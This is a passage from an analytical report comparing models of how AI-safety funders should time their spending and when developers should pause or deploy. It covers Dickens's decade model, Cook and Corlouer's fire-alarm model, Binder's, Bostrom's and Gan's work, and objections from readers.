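The illustrative model assumes a window and calculates how much to save for it. The two spending models below are about how fast donors should spend when no one knows what year AGI will arrive. Neither is built around a window, although one includes an optional warning period that resembles one. Three further models are about when a developer should pause or deploy. They leave out donors but describe danger and research productivity in more detail.

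### Deciding once a decade

In *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, Dickens (2021) tested the intuition that people who expect AGI sooner should spend faster. In the model, donors share a single pot of money. Once a decade they decide how much to spend on safety research, and they invest the rest. AGI arrives at an unknown date, and making it safe takes an unknown amount of research. Everyone dies if donors haven't paid for enough research by then; otherwise, donors can spend what is left on other good things.

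Let p be the chance that AGI arrives in a given decade, s(R) the chance that the research R paid for by then is enough, and M the money left. Donors choose the plan that gives the largest sum, over all decades, of

p × s(R) × log(M)

If AGI is most likely to arrive around 2050, the best spending rate peaks at about 3% of the money a year. If the median date is a century away, donors should spend nothing for 50 years and then about 1% a year. If it is only a decade away, they should spend 5% a year for the first decade, then 1% to 2% a year if AGI still hasn't arrived. Shorter timelines call for faster spending, but the best rate never exceeds about 5%.

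The limit is this low largely because the model assigns value to leftover money. In an earlier draft, donors cared only about avoiding extinction, and the best plan was to spend a much larger share of their money each decade, sometimes all of it. Dickens thought this assumption made the question trivial, since money with no other use should obviously go to safety, and changed it. The change makes sense for a foundation that also supports other causes, but the earlier draft seems more accurate for a fund that exists only to prevent an AI catastrophe.

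Because extinction counts as zero, the logarithm also makes the result depend on the unit of money. Spending half of a $10 billion fund lowers the logarithm by 3% if we measure the fund in dollars and by 7.5% if we measure it in millions of dollars. The exact percentages therefore deserve little weight.

This model can't represent a window of months because donors make decisions ten years apart. It also assumes that money turns into research instantly at any scale and that a dollar buys the same amount of research in every decade, so donors wait only to earn investment returns. The 5% limit therefore can't be used to decide whether to hold a reserve for a period when research becomes more productive.

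A higher return on waiting can change the answer a great deal. When a reader asked about people instead of money, Dickens tried assuming a 20% return on recruiting and training. The best plan was then to build capacity and do no direct research until 2050, before devoting about 30% of each decade's labour to research. Dickens wasn't sure this was the right way to model labour, but it suggests that a large productivity multiplier would also move the result far from 5%.

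### Stocks of money, research and influence

Cook and Corlouer let spending vary continuously and divide it between research and influence over AI developers. Their single funder controls all the money set aside for AI risk and wants to maximise the chance that AGI goes well. With their default values, money M, research R and influence I change each year as follows:

M′ = r·M − x − y

R′ = x^0.3 − 0.03·R

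I′ = c·y^0.2·I^0.3 − 0.25·I

Here x is yearly spending on research, y is yearly spending on influence, and r is the growth rate of the money. The growth rate starts at 20% a year and declines towards 8.5%. The exponents 0.3 and 0.2 describe diminishing returns, and the illustrative model uses 0.3. The factor c falls as more people compete to influence developers, until a unit of influence costs 50 times what it did in 2015.

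The stock of influence loses half its value in 2.8 years, and the stock of research in about 23 years. The research figure rests on a guess that between 1% and 30% of research on the language models of 2022 would still be useful if AGI came only in 2050. It also assumes that the loss depends on how much time has passed. If research instead became obsolete as capability advanced, much of the loss would come during takeoff, when a funder has the least time to replace it.

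Research and influence combine into a single measure of preparedness, S:

S = (γ·R^0.3 + (1 − γ)·I^0.3)^(1/0.3)

The weight γ sets their relative importance. Either can partly make up for a lack of the other, but a funder does best with some of both. The chance of success then follows an S-shaped curve:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−l·(S − S₀)))

A larger S₀ means safety takes more preparation, and a larger l makes the curve steeper. The funder weights the chance of success in each year by the chance that AGI arrives in that year, and discounts later years by 2% a year to account for other disasters. A computer searches for the spending path with the highest total. The search doesn't always find the best path, so the reported gains are lower bounds.

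The table gives the approximate best annual spending rate for 2022 to 2030, as a share of the fund. The figures in brackets show how much better the best path performs than spending a constant 4% a year.

| Difficulty of making AGI safe | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% (38% better) | 18% (18% better) | 15% (12% better) |
| Medium | 30% (39% better) | 12% (15% better) | 10% (12% better) |
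| Hard | 35% (12% better) | 8% (6% better) | 5% (2% better) |

"Easy" means that safety work would have had a 25% chance of success if AGI had arrived in 2022, "medium" means 10% and "hard" means 4%. The funder should spend at the highest rate, 35% a year, if AGI is near and safety is hard. That case doesn't bring the largest gain, though, and the chance of success stays fairly low even on the best path. If safety is hard and AGI is far off, the timing of spending hardly matters.

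These rates are far above Dickens's because the funder puts no value on money left over after AGI, and research in any one year has sharply diminishing returns, so it is better to start early and spread the spending out. The rates are also higher because part of the budget goes to influence, which was becoming more expensive.

The model has around 40 rough inputs. Cook, who chose the defaults, reported thinking about each for at least five minutes, and sometimes no longer. The starting fund of $4 billion was about an eighth of the estimated $32.3 billion held by sympathetic donors. More than half of that $32.3 billion belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose fortune collapsed within weeks of publication. In the model, halving the starting fund lowers the overall measure of success from 0.32 to 0.22.

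A later version drew nearly all the inputs from probability distributions and looked for simple rules that did well on average. The best constant spending rate was 4% to 6% a year. If the rate could change once, the best plan was about 8% a year until 2030 and 6% afterwards. This version used few samples, but its recommendation is easier to defend than 35% because it doesn't require a funder to know how hard safety is or when AGI will come.

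Cook and Corlouer also built a model that comes closer to supporting a reserve. It divides a community's assets into capacity that grows, such as skills, people and trust, and short-lived work that helps only if AGI arrives soon afterwards, such as applying safety ideas to current systems. The community can convert capacity into short-lived work, but that work loses most of its value within about two years. If AGI is likely around 2030, the best plan is to convert 5% to 10% of capacity a year. If the median arrival date is 2040 or 2050, the best plan is to convert no more than about 3% a year at first and much more around the expected arrival. This supports saving capacity until AGI is close, but that capacity includes trained people and trusted organisations, and a foundation has to spend money early to have them later.

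### The fire alarm

The main model's closest equivalent to a window is the "fire alarm", a signal from which the funder learns exactly when AGI will arrive. It is off by default, so the rates in the table assume no alarm. When it is on, the funder has half a year, in which it can spend 10% of the remaining money. The percentage is low because some investments are hard to sell, transactions can be slow, and the funder may doubt that the alarm is real.

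To set the length of the period, Cook and Corlouer imagined that a leading company had built AGI but was holding it back for safety reasons. They asked how long a less cautious rival would need to catch up, and guessed six months, with a 90% range from one month to two years. The period could therefore begin after the first dangerous system exists. In this report's terms, it would then be a pause after the window has closed, during which researchers study a contained system.

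During the alarm, the exponent for research spending falls from 0.3 to 0.05. By the same formula as for the reserve in the illustrative model, a sum m spent evenly over a period T then produces new research in proportion to

m^0.05 × T^0.95

Doubling the money adds about 3.5% to new research, while doubling the time adds about 93%. A funder would need about half a million (2^19) times as much money to match the benefit of doubling the time. These figures leave out existing research. In the model, doubling the research that exists when the alarm sounds makes new research about 23% faster.

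Cook and Corlouer set the exponent at only 0.05 because they expected that few people could still contribute. They thought only a few highly skilled researchers, perhaps inside the company, would have the information and tools to do useful work, and that outsiders might panic or coordinate badly. They also noted that people would finally know what AGI looked like and could carry out plans prepared beforehand, but such a low exponent gives these advantages almost no weight.

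If they are right, the case for a large reserve is weak. In the illustrative model, the best reserve for a one-year window with a multiplier of 5 was 71% of the fund. Lowering the exponent inside the window to 0.05 cuts this to about 14%, if the multiplier is again matched at a spending rate of $10 million a year.

An alarm is still very valuable, with the gains reported earlier of 36% for six months and 56% for a year. The longer alarm doubles both the time and the share of the fund that can be spent (from 10% to 20%), so the spending rate stays the same and new research doubles. If that share had stayed at 10%, new research would still have risen by 93%, so almost all the extra benefit comes from the additional six months.

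Cook and Corlouer don't establish why the alarm also raised the best rate of spending beforehand, so the following is an interpretation of their equations. Half as much saved money buys only 3.4% less new research during the alarm, so a funder loses little by having less saved when it begins. That removes a reason to save, but it doesn't explain why early spending would be more attractive than it was without an alarm.

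The S-shaped curve may account for the rest. Suppose that work during the alarm would raise the chance of success from 10% to 30%. The curve is about 2.3 times as steep at 30% as at 10%, so a little extra preparation from earlier years adds about 2.3 times as much to the chance of success as it would without that work. Early research also speeds up the work done during the alarm. If that work increases the research stock by half, each extra unit of earlier research becomes about 1.13 units by the end.

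The later version with random inputs fits this interpretation. In it, research has the same returns before and after the alarm, and Cook expected that removing the alarm would probably raise the best spending rate, which would make an alarm a reason to save. Whether expecting a window should speed up or slow down earlier spending seems to depend on how much research funders can still buy once the window opens.

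The model could represent a more favourable window. Cook and Corlouer suggest that someone who expects a slow takeoff with very capable AI tools could turn on the alarm and set high returns to research. Those settings match the situation described in the case for a reserve. But the gains of 36% and 56% come from the pessimistic setting, so they aren't evidence for that case.

### Objections from readers

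One reader found that the model's comparison of spending before and during the alarm wrongly depends on the unit of money, because the two periods have different exponents. With a research budget of $400 million a year measured in millions, 400^0.3 is about 6.0 and 400^0.05 is about 1.35, so research is much less productive during the alarm. Measured in billions, the same budget gives 0.76 and 0.96, so research is more productive during the alarm. Cook replied that the main results had no alarm and that measuring in millions at least made research less productive during it, as intended. The proposed fix was to use the same exponent in both periods and a separate multiplier for the alarm, as the illustrative model does.

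The same reader thought the errors were large enough to make the model's numbers unreliable, although its general approach could suit someone who controls the whole AI safety budget. A foundation that controls only part of the budget also has to consider how others will respond, which makes this a game theory problem. If others will spend $4 billion on research during an alarm and the exponent is 0.05, another $100 million adds only about 0.1% to new research. In that case, the foundation should spend nearly everything before the alarm unless it can pay for something the others would neglect.

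Cook thought it was reasonable to model a single funder because people working on AI risk share a goal and probably don't change AI companies' behaviour much. That assumption was more plausible in 2022 than it is now, when AI developers can spend far more on safety than a foundation does.

Other readers doubted the high spending rates. At 35% a year, a $4 billion fund would spend $1.4 billion in its first year. Open Philanthropy spent $80 million on AI risk in 2021, and the FTX Future Fund granted about $31 million in roughly a year. One reader suspected that grantmakers were already funding everything they thought worthwhile, and that lavish spending might damage the field's reputation. Neither problem can arise in the model, because an extra dollar always buys some research.

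This objection is a strong argument against a sudden twelvefold increase but a weaker one for saving. Cook and Corlouer acknowledge that funders had too few staff to check proposals and too few large projects that could use the money well, but they also point out that early grants can create projects and relieve the shortage. A funder that saves because good organisations are scarce, and pays for no new ones, may face the same shortage when the window opens.

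Another reader thought the separate model of capacity might be self-contradictory, because the heaviest conversion comes after AGI's most likely date. This happens because capacity grows faster than the chance of AGI declines, so waiting keeps looking worthwhile. The mathematics is consistent, but it allows a community to prepare best for a date when AGI has probably already arrived. A funder who worries about a short window should be wary of any plan that allows this.

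The model also leaves out safety research that others would do anyway. Cook and Corlouer think this is probably its biggest weakness, especially if AGI is far off. The omission is harmless if others do little research, but if they do a lot, the funder's own spending path hardly matters.

### Waiting before deployment

Damon Binder's 2021 model of deployment risk is the source of the rule, described earlier, for when to release a superintelligent system. If the initial deployment risk is P, it falls at a rate d, and the background risk is b a year, the chance of coming through safely after a wait of t years is

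e^(−b·t) × (1 − P·e^(−d·t))

Suppose P is 20%, b is 0.1% and d is 10%. The best wait is about 30 years and the total risk is 3.9%, most of it from background disasters during the wait. If research doubled d to 20%, the best wait would fall to about 18 years and the total risk to 2.3%. Faster safety research is valuable even to an extremely patient developer because it shortens the wait.

The model does not include donations, but we can suppose that a donation raises d for a few years. The order of the work then hardly matters, provided it is finished before deployment, because in the model the system does no harm until its developer releases it. The case for spending early in a dangerous period requires the additional assumption that some of the danger arrives before the final decision.

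Bostrom's 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence allows the rate of safety progress to change once the system exists. Under many of its assumptions, the best plan is to build the system quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that deploying the system as soon as it exists carries a 20% risk. Research lowers that risk at a rate of 5% a year before the system exists, 70% during the first year afterwards and 5% again from then on. Each year of waiting brings a 1% loss, roughly the share of people who die of ordinary causes in a year.

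A one-year pause lowers the risk from 20% to about 10%, which is easily worth the delay. A second year would lower the risk by only about half a percentage point, while the delay would lose about 0.9 points. Waiting a year before building the system would have the same small effect on the final risk and lose the same amount. The best plan is therefore to build the system without delay, pause for a year, and then deploy it.

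The conclusion depends heavily on whose interests count. If the loss from waiting were only 0.1% a year, as it might be for someone concerned mainly with humanity's long-term survival, both of the rejected delays would be worthwhile. Bostrom counts only people alive today, so a foundation focused on existential risk shouldn't adopt his preference for speed without changing that input. He also warns that a badly designed pause can backfire, for instance by letting unused computing power accumulate.

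Donors can learn more from the burst of safety progress than from the recommended speed, because the burst is a good reason to have money ready when a developer builds the system. But a fund that needs three months to start, or whose grantees can't study the system, would miss much of the benefit.

### Where to put a pause

In Gan's model of an 18-month takeoff, a company pauses capability research for 12 months, gives the freed computing power to safety, and then follows its original development path a year late. Unlike Binder's system, the company's AI models create hazard throughout the takeoff, so the date of the pause matters.

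If all safety knowledge keeps its value, the benefit of a short pause, per month of waiting, is

m × A − w

Here m is the safety knowledge gained in a month, A is the total hazard still ahead, and w is the monthly hazard from the current model during a pause. At the start, m is about 0.186, A is 1.386 and w is 0.002, so a month of pausing reduces the total hazard by about 0.255. As development continues, there is less hazard left to reduce and the current model becomes more dangerous. After month 16.7, a month of pausing adds more hazard than it removes.

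Waiting could be favoured if safety research becomes more productive as models improve, or if knowledge gained early loses value as capability advances. The table shows how each assumption changes the effect of a full 12-month pause. Without the pause, the chance of catastrophe is 75% in every row.

| Productivity at the end of takeoff | Knowledge kept over the whole takeoff | Best month to start | Fall in risk if the pause starts at once | Fall in risk from the best start |
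|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as at the start | All | 0 | 60.2 points | 60.2 points |
| Three times as high | All | 0 | 59.8 points | 59.8 points |
| Same as at the start | Half | 2.1 | 44.4 points | 44.4 points |
| Three times as high | Half | 9.2 | 44.8 points | 47.9 points |

Tripling productivity doesn't by itself justify waiting. Losing half of the early knowledge makes waiting worth only 0.03 points, and even with both, the gain is about 3 percentage points.

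The size of the pause helps explain this. If knowledge keeps its value, a year of concentrated research at the start divides all later hazard by about nine, leaving so little that making the research somewhat more productive saves little more. More hazard remains if early knowledge fades, so a later pause can help more. In that case, a pause at month 9.2 produces about 39% more lasting protection than the same pause at the start, and only about 6% of the full-speed hazard has passed by then.

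By month 9.2 on Gan's capability path, AI has covered only 18% of the range between the start and end of takeoff. The example window used earlier opens at 25%, in month 11. So even in the case most favourable to waiting, the best pause starts before the window opens, though it would last well past month 11, when the window would have opened without a pause.

In a 36-month takeoff, the best start under the same two assumptions moves to month 26.1, when AI has covered 26% of the capability range. Waiting until then gains about 6 percentage points over acting at the start. If knowledge fades but productivity stays constant, the best start is month 21.3, and waiting gains only about 1 point. A slower takeoff gives a developer more time to wait safely, but it doesn't make waiting far better than acting at the start.

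A legal limit on monthly hazard could force the pause to start later than the date that minimises total risk. Suppose the limit is 0.15 a month, productivity triples and half of early knowledge fades. Only pauses starting between months 13.5 and 15.8 keep the hazard below the limit throughout. Research from earlier pauses fades too much to protect the final models, and later pauses begin after the company has broken the limit. The best permitted start, month 13.5, reduces the chance of catastrophe by 43.2 points, compared with 47.9 without the limit.

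In the model in Gan's companion paper, computing power for safety is taken from customers. The best ratio of safety computing to customer computing falls over time, by at least 10.5% a month while the company can freely adjust both. Safety work comes early partly because early knowledge protects against more of the remaining hazard, and partly because the loss from taking computing power from customers grows as the company's models improve and its total computing power increases.

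This result holds only if services to customers count equally whenever they occur, apart from a small discount. It also requires that danger end with the takeoff and that safety progress depend on the share of computing power devoted to safety, not the amount. Under those conditions, reversing the decline would require safety research to become more than 3.16 times as productive over the takeoff, and even that may not be enough.

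A falling ratio also needn't mean less safety work. Total computing power grows by about 12% a month in the scenario, so if the customer share stayed constant and the ratio fell at its minimum rate, computing power for safety would remain almost unchanged. "Early" in this result partly means that safety doesn't receive its full share of later growth.

Both are working papers that have not been peer reviewed, and Gan used Anthropic's Claude to help derive the algebra and write the code. The scenario's 75% risk and its estimate of how much a year of research helps are based on the AI Futures Project's judgments. The order of the effects is more reliable than the exact months.

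### What changes when the decision is about money

Binder, Bostrom and Gan all study choices that belong to developers or regulators. A donor can't pause capability research or delay a deployment. Most grants are also far too small to cut the total hazard to a ninth, and they don't change the development schedule. These differences can change the best time to spend.

For a small grant, the value of an extra unit of research is its productivity multiplied by the hazard still ahead. Take Gan's hazard path, let productivity triple over the takeoff and assume that all knowledge keeps its value. Relative to a grant at the start, the same grant at capability F is worth

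3^F × (9 − 9^F) / 8

where F runs from 0 to 1. The nines come from Gan's assumption that danger per step of capability rises ninefold. This value is 1.20 in month 11, peaks at 1.30 in month 15.1 and falls to 1.08 by month 17. A developer should therefore pause at the start, while a small donor facing the same hazards and the same rise in productivity should wait until takeoff is well under way.

The two results are consistent because the developer's situation differs from the donor's in two ways. The developer's pause, unlike the grant, is large enough to use up most of the benefit of further research. The developer also has customers whose growing need for computing power accounts for most of the 3.16-fold threshold. For a small grant, productivity has to rise by only about 32% over the takeoff before some delay beats spending at the start.

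This modestly supports keeping a reserve. The best date gives a gain of 30% and leaves less than three months before takeoff ends. Even the prepared funder in the earlier example, who needs 3.5 months to turn money into research, would have to start by about month 11.6 to have researchers working at the peak.

Spending by others could also reverse the result. By month 15.1, the computing power that Gan's company devotes to safety has grown almost sixfold. If the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to the square root of that total, it drops to about 42% of its starting level. Multiplying this by 1.30 gives about 0.54, so a late grant for the same kind of research would be worth little more than half as much as an early one. The 30% gain from waiting applies only to research that the company and other funders neglect.

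Very little of the hazard in any of these scenarios comes before takeoff begins, so the need to protect against danger in those years gives donors little reason to hurry. The reasons to spend during that time are the ones in the spending models: AGI may arrive sooner than expected, returns diminish if a funder spends too much at once, and some of what a funder needs at the end takes years to build.
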